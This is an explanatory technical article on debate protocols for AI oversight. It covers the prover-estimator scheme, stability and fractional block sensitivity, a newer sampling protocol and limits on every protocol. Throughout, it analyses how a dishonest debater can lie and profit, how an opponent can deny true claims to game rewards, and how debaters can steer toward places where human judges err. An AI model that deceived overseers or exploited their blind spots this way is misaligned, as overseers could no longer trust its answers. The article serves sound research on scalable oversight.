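### An average over questions

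The bound applies to Alice's average payoff, so Bob can still lose badly on particular questions. Suppose δ is 0.001 and, on one question in 10,000, Alice can locate the flaw and Bob's estimates are completely wrong. These questions add at most about 0.0001 to the average gap on a test that scores between 0 and 1, so Bob still passes. Alice can profit from lying on them, but they are too rare to raise her average payoff by much.

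Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspected that an average-case guarantee was the best possible. But in October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a different protocol with a guarantee for every individual question.

### Alice commits first

Bob's circuit queries Alice, so it suits only one particular Alice. The theorem guarantees that for every strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob can hold her payoff down, but it doesn't provide a single Bob who can do this against every Alice.

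The matching solution concept in game theory is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy, and the follower, Bob, sees it and chooses his best response. Alice therefore picks the strategy that gives her the best outcome after Bob responds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes this as harder to train for, and a much weaker guarantee, than a dominant strategy, which is a player's best choice no matter what the opponent does.

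To approximate this order of play in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Otherwise, when Alice learned to recognise a new kind of flaw, Bob's estimates would still be suited to an Alice who couldn't recognise it, and training would reward her for exploiting him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that, at such an equilibrium, Alice would give the wrong answer to fewer than 5% of questions. This assumes that η is 1% of the honest prover's reward and that no debater could gain more than 1% of that reward by switching strategies. It also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim on all but 1% of questions, and that she has a ρ-stable argument on all but 1%. If she were wrong more often, she could earn noticeably more by switching to the honest strategy.

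That last step needs stability, because without it the honest strategy might not be worthwhile. The limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff doesn't need stability, because the proof compares Bob's estimates with the truth separately in each round and never assumes that small errors in the subclaims stay small in the claim above. In the bound, ρ only sets the size of the initial reward. Alice gains no advantage over Bob by defending a falsehood with a thousand-step argument that fails if any one step fails. But if the honest argument for a true claim is just as fragile, she may not be able to win with it.

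### What Bob can learn from Alice

The proof also helps explain why Irving answers the objection about hidden knowledge by saying that the debaters should have access to the same heuristics. Suppose Alice can factor the long number and always picks the interval that contains the factor. One test checks the interval Alice would pick and scores 1 if the factor is there. It averages 1 on the truth, but only one third on estimates that spread the doubt equally across the intervals. The construction therefore moves Bob's doubt onto the interval Alice would pick, and she earns little by calling his estimate too high. If she changes her choice in response to his new estimates, the construction tests them against the new choice as well. Bob doesn't need to know how to factor, because he can use Alice's choice as evidence against her.

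This works only if Bob has access to everything Alice bases her choice on. In the formal model he does, because Alice's strategy depends only on information they both see. A real Alice could have private notes, such as the two primes she multiplied to make the number, and a copy of her without those notes would not help Bob.

Gurkenglas, the commenter who raised the objection, pointed out that Brown-Cohen and Irving hadn't stated the assumption that Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob. Irving agreed, and said that any result of this sort needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition. The protocol doesn't enforce that condition, so whoever trains the debaters has to make sure it holds.

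### Biased judges

Charlie Steiner's objection about judges who distrust negative-sounding claims affects a different assumption. In the proof, human verdicts define the truth at the bottom of the tree, and the true answers to the subclaims always combine into the true answer to the claim above. With Steiner's judges, the answer to a claim can depend on how Alice words its parts. The judges might accept that a trial went well but reject that nothing went wrong in it. Bob has to give a probability for the claim before he sees her wording.

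In his reply, Irving compared debate to a fast way of evaluating a very large computation. The full computation would follow every branch of the tree and ask people about every statement at the bottom. Debate is safe if that computation gives safe answers even when slightly disturbed, and if training for debate leads to one of those answers. Biased judges can make the full computation give a wrong answer, and even a perfect debate protocol would then only reproduce that answer faster. Irving was particularly worried about using such methods to supervise AI research on safety, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

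The worry applies to real judges too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can cause systematic errors in methods of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and so concentrates the remaining ones where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If Alice can choose the wording and the path through the tree, she has many chances to find such places.

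Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, had already sketched a partial remedy. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob may then replace the human answers to up to that fraction of the possible questions with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument survives any set of errors of that size. Irving wasn't confident that this would still work for debaters with limited computing power, and left open whether it could be combined with recursive debate.

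The error rate also depends on which questions one counts. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer almost every debate into the other 1%. A reader of Irving's post raised a related worry about Bob. If the question is whether one particular program ever stops, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all answers about programs. Bob could replace all of them and stay within his limit, leaving Alice no way to defend a true claim.

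Another reader asked how to choose ε without correct answers to check people against. One suggestion was to put more effort into some questions, such as by giving a team of experts more time, and see how often the answers change. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. This would base ε on how much error the system can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

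## How much an honest argument may amplify errors

Human judges mostly make mistakes by accident, but Bob has a reason to deny true claims deliberately, because doing so lowers Alice's initial reward. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover with a suitable argument still receives a minimum payoff. It holds only if small errors in the subclaims can't add up too quickly to a large error in the claim above.

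### Denying a claim in small pieces

Suppose the long number is prime. Alice says so and presents three intervals, none of which contains a factor. The tree has twenty levels, and the rewards are calculated for an assumed ρ of 1.5. If Bob agrees with her throughout, she gets the initial reward of 1/1.5^21, or about 0.0002.

Bob instead gives her claim a probability of 0. When he sees the three intervals, he gives the same answers as he did when the number was composite and its one factor was equally likely to be in any of them. These answers are consistent with his denial. His error on the claim was 1, but his error on each interval is only a third. Alice picks one interval and splits it, and his error falls to a ninth. After twenty rounds, the human confirms that the last interval contains no factor, and Alice receives about one 3.5-billionth of a point.

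She would have received almost the same for lying about a composite number. This time Bob has invented the flaw, but he still doesn't have to say where it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in the worst case, an error of around 1/q in each of q subclaims can hide a very large error in the claim they support.

A majority vote lets a debater shrink an error less at each level than AND does. To deny outright that most of three trials were positive, he has to be wrong by at least two thirds about at least one of them. Over ten levels of majority votes, he can reduce a complete denial at the top to an error of 1.7% at the bottom. With AND, he could reduce it to 0.0017%.

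### A limit on growth

The stability condition limits how much Bob can hide in this way. Let t be the true answers to the subclaims, z a combination drawn from some joint distribution, and M the aggregator. The argument is ρ-stable at this step if, for every joint distribution and every ε,

P(z_i ≠ t_i) ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P(M(z) ≠ M(t)) ≤ ρε.

The first half of the condition looks at each subclaim separately and puts no limit on how the errors coincide.

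If each of three positive trials is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong trials is at most 3ε. The vote fails only when at least two are wrong, so it fails with probability at most 1.5ε, which confirms the earlier value of 1.5. A single error is enough to make an AND of q true subclaims fail, so its probability of failure can reach qε.

ρ also depends on the true answers. If only two of the three trials were really positive, the majority is still positive, but an error about either of those two overturns the vote. Bob can assign a 10% probability to each of these errors, never both at once, and make the vote fail 20% of the time, so ρ is 2. The smallest ρ that works for a given aggregator and set of answers is called the fractional block sensitivity. Because a single ρ applies to the whole debate, it must be large enough for the step most sensitive to errors that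 Alice may need to defend.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a common check in medical and social research, in which people combining several studies leave out each one in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds. ρ-stability is a stricter requirement. The conclusion from three positive trials still holds if any one of them is wrong, but two trials that used the same faulty test could both be wrong at once.

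Because errors may coincide, ρ is at least 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims, so an argument can at best keep errors from growing. Some combination of wrong answers to the subclaims must overturn such a claim. Bob can give that combination with probability ε and otherwise tell the truth. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the claim itself is wrong with probability exactly ε.

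### Why lying costs Bob more than it saves

The proof of completeness adds up everything Bob could gain by lying. Bob's error about a claim is the distance between his probability and the truth. In a tree with two levels, let e₂ be his error about the top claim, e₁ his error about the subclaim Alice picks in the first round, and e₀ his error about the subclaim she picks in the second round, which the human then judges.

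An honest Bob loses only the initial reward of r³. If he is wrong by e₂ at the start, the random draw matches Alice's answer less often, and his expected loss falls by r³e₂.

In the first round, Alice correctly names the direction of his error. Her average reward is r² times the difference between e₂ and the probability, under his new distribution, that the claim gets the wrong answer. She then picks the subclaim with the largest error, so none of his errors about the subclaims exceeds e₁. By stability, the probability of a wrong answer under his new distribution is at most ρe₁. She therefore earns at least r²(e₂ − ρe₁), which equals r²e₂ − re₁ because r is 1/ρ. The second round works the same way, one level down. In the human check, she earns e₀.

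| Stage | The most Bob can gain on average, compared with being honest |
|---|---|
| Opening | r³e₂ |
| Round at level 2 | re₁ − r²e₂ |
| Round at level 1 | e₀ − re₁ |
| Human check | −e₀ |
| Total | (r³ − r²)e₂ |

Bob can gain in a round by keeping his errors about the subclaims large, but he loses the same amount in the next stage. In the last stage, the human check, he loses e₀, which cancels his gain from the previous round. After these cancellations, only the two terms with e₂ remain.

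With d levels, the total is (r^(d+1) − r^d) times his opening error. When ρ is greater than 1, r is less than 1 and the total is negative, so Bob does worse by lying. In the earlier debate about three trials, the tree had one level and Bob's opening error was 0.4. The formula gives him a loss of 0.09, the difference between the 0.44 Alice earned from an honest Bob and the 0.53 she earned when he said 0.6. If ρ were exactly 1, every stage would have the same weight and Bob could lie without losing anything, so the debate needs ρ above 1 even when the argument doesn't amplify errors.

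Alice is therefore guaranteed at least r^(d+1), or 1/ρ^(d+1), on average over the random draws. This guarantee holds on every question for which she has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answers to the subclaims, and it holds against every Bob, whatever his computing power. The limit on a dishonest Alice is weaker in both respects. Since honesty works against every Bob, Alice can safely commit to it before he chooses his strategy.

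The guarantee fails in the prime number example because the rewards were set for a ρ of 1.5, but the argument has a ρ of 3. If they were set for 3 instead, Bob could no longer profit from his denial, but the guaranteed payoff would be one part in 10 billion. Brown-Cohen and Irving observed that in the first version, the choice of reward ratio already determines how stable Alice's arguments have to be. This is also true of the revised version.

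### How many debates training needs

A very small guaranteed payoff is hard to detect in training because of the random variation between debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. For ten levels of majority votes among three true subclaims, ρ^d is about 58.

If Alice used AND at every level, one false statement among the 59,049 at the bottom of the tree could make her top claim false, and a Bob who chose branches at random would reach it only once in 59,049 debates on average. If she used majority votes instead, a claim would fail only if at least two of its three subclaims were false, and each of those would need two false subclaims of its own. At least 1,024 of the statements at the bottom, or about one in 58, would therefore have to be false to overturn the top claim, so Bob would have less searching to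 do.

The number of debates needed can be much higher than 58. Suppose Bob denies a true claim and spreads his error as thinly as ten levels of majority votes allow. Alice then averages 0.0173 per debate, compared with 0.0116 against an honest Bob, so he loses 0.0058 more per debate by lying. But the random draws in the consistency rewards give her payoff a standard deviation of about 0.18. Bob would have to play around 900 debates to learn that honesty was slightly better, because it takes that many to reduce the uncertainty in Alice's average to 0.0058. The number still grows in proportion to ρ^d.

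### The 2025 definition and its correction

The 2025 version of the protocol required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the claim they support. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's description, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. The formal definition used a fixed ε and a ρ between 0 and 1, and the main theorem set ρ to 1/2.

That definition also differed in measuring errors in conditional probabilities. Bob gave a probability for one subclaim at a time, conditional on the answers to the earlier ones. An argument counted as stable if changing all these probabilities by less than ε changed the probability of the claim above by less than ρε.

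With three positive trials and an ε of 0.1, Bob could give each trial at most a 10% chance of being negative, whether or not the earlier ones were negative. He does the most damage by using the full 10% each time, as though the trials were independent. The probability that two or more are negative is then 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The error in the vote is less than a third of the error in each trial, so the argument easily met the 2025 requirement.

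The revised definition limits only the marginal probability that each trial is negative. Bob can assign 85% probability to all three trials being positive, and 5% to each of the three outcomes in which exactly two are negative. Each trial is then negative 10% of the time, but the vote fails 15% of the time. The 2025 definition didn't count this as a small change. If the first trial is negative, the second is negative half the time, so a conditional probability is off by 50 percentage points although every marginal probability is off by only 10.

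The gap between the definitions is widest when the errors are small:

| Error allowed for each trial | Largest error in the vote, conditional (2025) | Largest error in the vote, marginal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 45% |

Three of the revision's six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error in the 2025 theorem. In a footnote, Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute the error to how the earlier version defined stability, and say that replacing conditional probabilities with marginal ones corrected it. Each new round of the protocol now starts from Bob's marginal probability for the chosen subclaim, whereas the 2025 version used his conditional probability given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims.

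With marginal probabilities, ρ is at least 1 for every claim that depends on its subclaims. A limit of a half would have excluded all of these claims, so the revision had to drop the requirement that errors shrink. Errors may now grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which lowers Alice's guaranteed payoff.

The 2025 version also had a drawback, and it was often larger. Its honest Alice ignored any error of ε or less. If Bob's opening error was larger than that, there had to be a last round in which his error about the current claim was still above ε. According to the 2025 proof, stability kept his new distribution in that round within ρε of the truth about the claim, which made him inconsistent by at least (1 − ρ)ε. Alice's reward for catching this inconsistency had to outweigh everything she might have lost in earlier rounds, so the rewards grew by a factor of 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) per level, which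 is 80 when ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5.

After ten levels, an honest Alice's reward would have been about 10^−21. The 2025 theorem avoided this by using shallow trees with very many subclaims per claim. With those values of ε and ρ, a claim needed more than 80 subclaims before the debate had any advantage over checking every statement. But the bound on the size of Bob's circuit contained a factor of 2^(2q), which is about 10^48 for 80 subclaims. In the revised version, the rewards for a majority of three true subclaims grow by a factor of only 1.5 per level. The corrected theorem makes a weaker assumption about errors and gives a much better payoff in this example.

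Before the correction, the definition required a smaller error in the claim than in its subclaims. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that this was a strong condition, since it excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The revised definition allows such a proof, with ρ equal to the number of subclaims. However, the debate then has no advantage over checking every statement, because the guaranteed payoff shrinks as fast as the tree grows.

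For a short proof, that may be acceptable. Barnes also wrote that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence about which debater is dishonest. The revised payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1) quantifies this trade-off. Three levels of AND with three subclaims each guarantee Alice 1/81, or 0.0123, and ten levels of majority votes guarantee her 0.0116. These payoffs are nearly equal, although the first argument has 27 statements at the bottom and the second has 59,049.

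### Usefulness and safety

When Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she may earn almost nothing by being honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. They describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

Alice needs only one stable argument, even if she could also make many unstable ones. She loses on average with unstable arguments, so training should teach her to look for stable ones. For example, she might have written correct code whose correctness depends on every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she supply good tests with it. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much but still conclude from all of them together that the code probably works.

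If no stable argument exists, however, training doesn't push Alice towards the truth either, because she earns almost nothing whether she lies or not. Safety then depends on the people running the debate noticing her low payoff and not relying on her answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Alice's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded, since it stays below a known threshold if the debaters can't find stable arguments they know how to defend. The average must cover many debates, since the random draws can easily outweigh the honest reward in any one of them. Bob must also be well trained, since Alice could exceed the threshold by exploiting a poor opponent's mistakes.

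## Measuring sensitivity exactly, and a debate without probabilities

One linear program finds the smallest ρ for an aggregator, without checking every joint distribution Bob could give. A linear program makes a sum as large or as small as a list of linear inequalities allows. Bob can use the same calculation to find which subclaims are worth checking. In October 2026, this calculation became the basis of a debate in which nobody states a probability.

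### Sensitive blocks

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose true answers, if reversed together, would reverse the answer to the claim above. With a majority vote over three positive trials, any two trials or all three form a sensitive block, but a single trial doesn't.

Now give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. The blocks that contain any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total that all the blocks together can reach:

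maximise Σ w_B, where for every subclaim i the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

*On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) states the program in this form. For the three trials, the best solution gives each pair a weight of 1/2. Each trial belongs to two pairs, so its total weight reaches the limit of 1, and the weights of the three pairs add up to 1.5.

This total equals the smallest stable ρ because the weights are Bob's error probabilities on a different scale. Any joint distribution gives a probability to each set of subclaims that Bob might get wrong. His chance of being wrong about one subclaim is the sum of the probabilities of the sets that contain it, and the stability condition caps that sum at ε. The claim above is wrong exactly when the set he gets wrong is a sensitive block. Dividing the probabilities by ε gives weights that satisfy the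 program, so the claim is wrong with probability at most ε times the program's value. Bob can reach this limit when ε is small enough by multiplying the best weights by ε, using the results as probabilities, and telling the truth the rest of the time.

*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) points out that with whole-number weights, the program would count sensitive blocks that don't overlap. That count is too crude for debate. Any two pairs out of three trials overlap, so the count is 1. It is still 1 for ten levels of majority votes, because any two sets of bottom statements that could overturn the top claim share a statement. The fractional value for the same tree is 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58, which matches how much searching Bob has to do.

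### Weights on the subclaims

A second linear program, the dual of the first, puts weights on the subclaims. Every sensitive block must contain a total weight of at least 1, and the overall total should be as small as possible:

minimise Σ t_i, where for every sensitive block B the weights t_i of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (Ben-David, Hatami and Tal, 2016) describes the two programs as packing and hitting. The first packs in as many blocks as possible without overloading any subclaim, and the second spreads weight over the subclaims so that it hits every block. A packing never has a larger total than a hitting, so if their totals are equal, both are optimal. A standard theorem guarantees that the best totals are equal.

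This makes individual values easy to check. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) note in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that the only sensitive blocks that matter are those with no smaller sensitive block inside them. Moving weight from a larger block to a smaller one inside it never breaks a limit.

| Aggregator and true answers | Smallest sensitive blocks | Weight on each block | Weight on each subclaim | Value |
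|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, three of three true | Each subclaim alone | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OR, three of three true | All three together | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Majority, three of three true | Any two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Majority, six of nine true | Any two of the six | 1/5 | 1/2 on the six, 0 on the rest | 3 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | Any 17 of the 66 | Equal shares | 1/17 on the 66, 0 on the rest | 3.9 |
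| Majority, 50 of 99 true | Each of the 50 alone | 1 | 1 on the 50, 0 on the rest | 50 |

In a majority vote, the value is the number of true subclaims divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn the result. It takes 17 errors to overturn a vote of 66 to 33, so its value is 66/17. A single error overturns a vote of 50 to 49, so its value is 50, and it is as fragile as an AND of 50 subclaims.

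The value can also differ greatly between a claim and its denial. Suppose Alice says that a number is composite and points to the one interval out of three that contains a factor. The subclaim "there is no factor here" is false for that interval and true for the other two. Only an error about that interval could change the answer to prime, so the value is 1. To show that a number is prime, she has to rule out all three intervals, so the value is 3.

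### Alice answers, Bob samples

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, turns the second program into a set of rules. Alice is still the prover, but Bob no longer estimates anything. Alice first answers the question yes or no. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. The aggregator must turn these answers into the answer she has already given for the claim, or she loses.
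2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at Alice's answers. If it is above the agreed ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. The next round is about Alice's answer to that subclaim.

After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer.

Suppose ρ is 3 and Alice claims that most of nine trials were positive. She says six were positive and three negative, when in fact at most four were positive. At least two of her six positive answers must be false. Bob's weights are equal for those six and zero for the other three, so he picks one of the six at random and has at least a one in three chance of finding a false answer. If Alice had claimed only five positive trials, the value would have been 5, above ρ, and she would have lost at once. She could make her case look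 more stable by calling all nine trials positive, which lowers the value to 1.8. But then at least five of her nine answers would be false, and Bob would have a better than even chance of finding a false one.

In general, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Correcting the answers in B would make all the subclaim answers true, and so would change the answer to the claim from hers to the true one. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. The next round then starts from another false answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the probability that Alice has already lost or must defend a false answer in front of the human is at least ρ^−d.

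With nine subclaims per claim, a ρ of 3 and four levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 81 debates on average, and the full tree has 6,561 statements at the bottom. With 99 subclaims per claim, 66 of them true, and again with four levels, he catches a false answer in at least one of about every 227 debates on average, and the tree has about 96 million statements at the bottom.

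A lying Alice can still win 80 debates out of 81, but an honest Alice wins every time, provided she can answer all the subclaims and keep the sensitivity within ρ. A single loss is therefore enough to expose a lie, and running 242 debates on the same question would expose one with 95% probability. Each debate needs at most one human verdict.

Those verdicts have to be very reliable. If 1% of them are wrong at random, an honest Alice has a 91% chance of losing at least one of the 242 debates. Whoever runs the debates would then have to judge her honesty by how often she loses, which is about 1% of the time if she is honest and may be only 2.2% if she is lying. The theorem avoids this problem because human verdicts define the truth in its model, and an honest Alice predicts them, mistakes included.

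### Stronger guarantees

Unlike the limit in prover-estimator debate, the new limit on a dishonest Alice holds for every question separately. It also holds however powerful she is and whatever she knows. Even if she has secretly multiplied two primes and knows where the flaw in her argument lies, this doesn't help her, because Bob's random choice doesn't rely on her ignorance. The result therefore doesn't need the "B knows what A knows" condition that Irving thought any such result would need.

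Bob's task is also much easier. He needs to understand how the subclaims support the claim, but not whether any of them is true. For ten subclaims, the second program has ten weights and at most 1,023 sensitive blocks to satisfy. The bound on the estimator's circuit in prover-estimator debate contains a factor of about a billion for the same number of subclaims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, not just part of a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is exactly true for Alice, who can't do better than win every debate, but only loosely true for Bob. If he can see which subclaim is false, he does better in a single debate by picking it than by sampling. Sampling is close to the best he can do only when there are enough debates to catch a lie almost every time.

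The new rules are no more lenient toward fragile arguments. If Alice claims that the long composite number is prime and offers her three intervals, she loses in the first round because their value of 3 exceeds a limit of 1.5. She would also lose if she made the same argument about a number that was prime. Raising ρ to 3 would let her continue in both cases, but over twenty levels Bob would be guaranteed only about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of catching a lie.

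### A limit on every protocol

No other protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts can get much below ρ^d. To prove this, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* combines Bob and the judge into a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree and can question Alice without limit, but it can ask for human verdicts on only m statements.

Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. However the checker divides its attention among a claim's subclaims, some sensitive block gets at most 1/ρ of it. This is because if one draws a block at random in proportion to the weights w_B, each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in it, so the drawn block gets at most that share on average. The same is true inside each subclaim of the neglected block. After d levels, some set of bottom statements could reverse the top claim but gets at most ρ^−d of the checker's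 attention. The chance that the checker looks at any of them is then at most m/ρ^d, and if it looks at none of them, it can't tell whether the top claim is true or false.

The checker therefore needs at least 0.9ρ^d verdicts to be right 95% of the time in either case. With ρ = 3 and four levels, that is 73 verdicts. The debate above used up to 242, so a better protocol could save at most about two thirds of them.

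This limit counts everything Bob looks up, as well as what the judge reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only the judge's reading and gives the debaters unlimited power. In one protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob names a step that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step and three values, which takes about 23 bits for a million steps. ρ^d reflects the work of searching for the error, which an all-powerful Bob doesn't have to do.

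The proof assumes that the statements at the bottom are all different, since one verdict would otherwise settle several of them, and that the only way to learn anything about a verdict is to ask for it. The example of the long number shows how much the second assumption leaves out. The Miller–Rabin test reveals that one of the intervals contains a factor without anyone looking inside them, because arithmetic connects the answers. Classical results on interactive proofs achieve more by using the code that computes the answers, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

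### Checking without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, start from a similar condition and do without Bob. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Their protocols have one prover and a verifier who can ask for a small number of human answers.

They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. In one protocol, the prover lists all the questions and answers in the computation and commits to the list with a cryptographic hash, so later changes can be detected. The prover then shows that the list leads to the claimed result and reveals about 1/ε randomly chosen entries for the verifier to check. A false result requires more than a fraction ε of the entries to be wrong, so this check is likely to find a wrong entry.

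If a claimed vote of 66 to 33 gives the wrong result, at least 17 of the 99 answers must be wrong. Checking one of the 99 at random finds an error at least 17% of the time, while Bob, who checks only the 66 positive answers, finds one at least 26% of the time. The gap widens in deeper trees. With four levels and six of nine subclaims true at each, as few as 16 wrong statements out of 6,561 can reverse the top claim. A random check may find an error only once in 410 attempts, while Bob finds one once in 81.

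Robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer has the same weight. But neither method replaces the other. Chen and colleagues' method requires a full description of the computation at the start, and their prover has to carry out the whole computation. In a debate, Alice only has to develop the path that Bob chooses.

They also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust. If the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a function so regular that errors in a few places spread almost everywhere, the verifier needs only one answer. The limit of ρ^d applies when the answers have no such structure, so this result doesn't contradict it. The protocol might suit a database, which can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody has shown that human judgement is regular enough.

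### What Bob's probabilities add

Prover-estimator debate and the new protocol work for the same problems, namely those where Alice has an argument with sensitivity at most ρ at every step and can answer all its subclaims. Bob's probabilities are therefore not essential for dealing with obfuscated arguments. The new protocol still attaches numbers to subclaims, but they measure how much the claim depends on each subclaim, not how likely the subclaim is to be true.

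Probabilities let Bob use knowledge about a claim even when he can't trace that knowledge to any of the claim's parts. In a prover-estimator debate, the Miller–Rabin test lets him accept a prime and reject a composite number, even though Alice's argument has the same form in both cases. Under the new rules, the outcome depends only on the form of the argument, so what Bob knows about the number makes no difference.

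But Bob may not share this knowledge honestly, since a fragile argument can leave him better off denying that a prime is prime than admitting it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether another protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and so accept arguments too sensitive for either of these two protocols.

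## Which arguments are stable enough

Both protocols reward an honest Alice only if she can find an argument with low sensitivity. A claim about what most drug trials show already rests on a vote among the trials, but a proof, a legal case or a piece of software usually contains steps that all have to hold, so one failed step can break the argument. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate included a general method for making such arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence.

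### Voting on every step

The method is a simpler version of one that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable components. If a component sometimes gives the wrong output, an engineer can run several copies and use the majority output. The majority output is wrong only if most of the copies fail at once, which is rare if they fail independently.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated an argument as a circuit of this kind. In its original form, each claim is an AND of smaller claims, and at the bottom are human judgements about single steps. They rebuilt it from the bottom up:

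1. For each human judgement, find several independent pieces of evidence on the same point, and use their majority in place of the single judgement.
2. Make several copies of the lowest layer of claims, each with fresh evidence, and let the copies vote on every claim.
3. Do the same at each layer until the votes reach the top question.

Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and Bob is wrong about each piece of evidence 10% of the time, independently. With one piece of evidence per subclaim, the claim fails 65% of the time. Five pieces per subclaim reduce the failure rate to 8%, and seven reduce it to 2.7%. The 2025 theorem allowed a failure rate of at most half Bob's error rate, or 5%, so Alice needs seven pieces per subclaim.

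She also needs new evidence for every layer. An argument with three layers takes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 independent pieces of evidence for each of the original judgements. In the paper's terms, the judgements have to be s-supported, with s = 343.

To count pieces as independent, the theorem required each one to be right with a probability above 1 − ε/4n, whatever all the other pieces showed. n is the length of the question and ε is the error allowed to Bob. For a question of 1,000 bits and an ε of 10%, each piece's chance of being wrong had to be below 1 in 40,000. Because the theorem allowed the judge so few mistakes, the votes mainly served to absorb Bob's doubts.

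### Why independence matters for safety

Nothing in the debate can show whether the evidence is independent. Suppose Alice claims that the patients in a trial received the right dose, and offers seven records that all show it. The judge may find all seven genuine, but they would look the same if someone had copied them from one mistaken log. Asking the judge more questions only produces more verdicts on single records. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2025 version and said that independence had to be established by other means. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving left it as an open question for experiments whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if the three are independent.

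Elsewhere in prover-estimator debate, a failure of stability only makes the debate less useful, because an honest Alice gets too little reward. A failure of independence can also make it unsafe. The rebuilt argument is about what most of the evidence shows, and the theorem's guarantee that this nearly always matches the answer to the original question depends on independence. If all seven records come from the same mistaken log, Alice can truthfully say that most of them show the right dose. Bob has nothing to correct, so Alice wins even though the dose was wrong.

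### A shared blind spot

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out how badly the vote can fail when one of its assumptions is false. The post addresses the 2025 version, whose Theorem 8.3 contains the voting method, and accepts that the theorem is correct under its assumptions. The post's author, a 14-year-old who studies the subject independently, asked for scrutiny because nobody who works on debate had checked the argument.

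In its model, all the pieces of evidence depend on one hidden assumption. The pieces are all wrong when it fails and all right otherwise. If it fails 10% of the time, each piece has a 10% error rate, just as it would if the errors were independent, so checking pieces one at a time doesn't show that their errors are linked. But a majority vote among the pieces is also wrong 10% of the time, however many there are. With independent errors, a vote among 21 pieces would be wrong only about once in 740,000 times.

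Evidence in different parts of the tree may also depend on the same assumption. According to the post, this is likely when one model, or a family of similar models, produces all the evidence. If that assumption is false, it could overturn several claims that seemed to have separate support.

The post goes on to ask what a judge could conclude from knowing the error rate p of each vote and the correlation c between any two votes. For a very large number of interchangeable votes, Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity strays far from its average, limits the chance that the majority is wrong to

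c·p(1 − p) / (c·p(1 − p) + (½ − p)²).

With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of only 0.01, this is 0.56%. Ten such votes feeding an AND could then fail 5.6% of the time in total, more than the 5% allowed, and no amount of extra evidence would lower that figure.

The post also expresses the same correlation as a limit of 100 effective votes, because the share of wrong votes varies as much as it would with 100 independent votes. This understates the problem, since the majority of 100 independent votes with a 10% error rate would be wrong less than once in 10^20 attempts, rather than once in 180.

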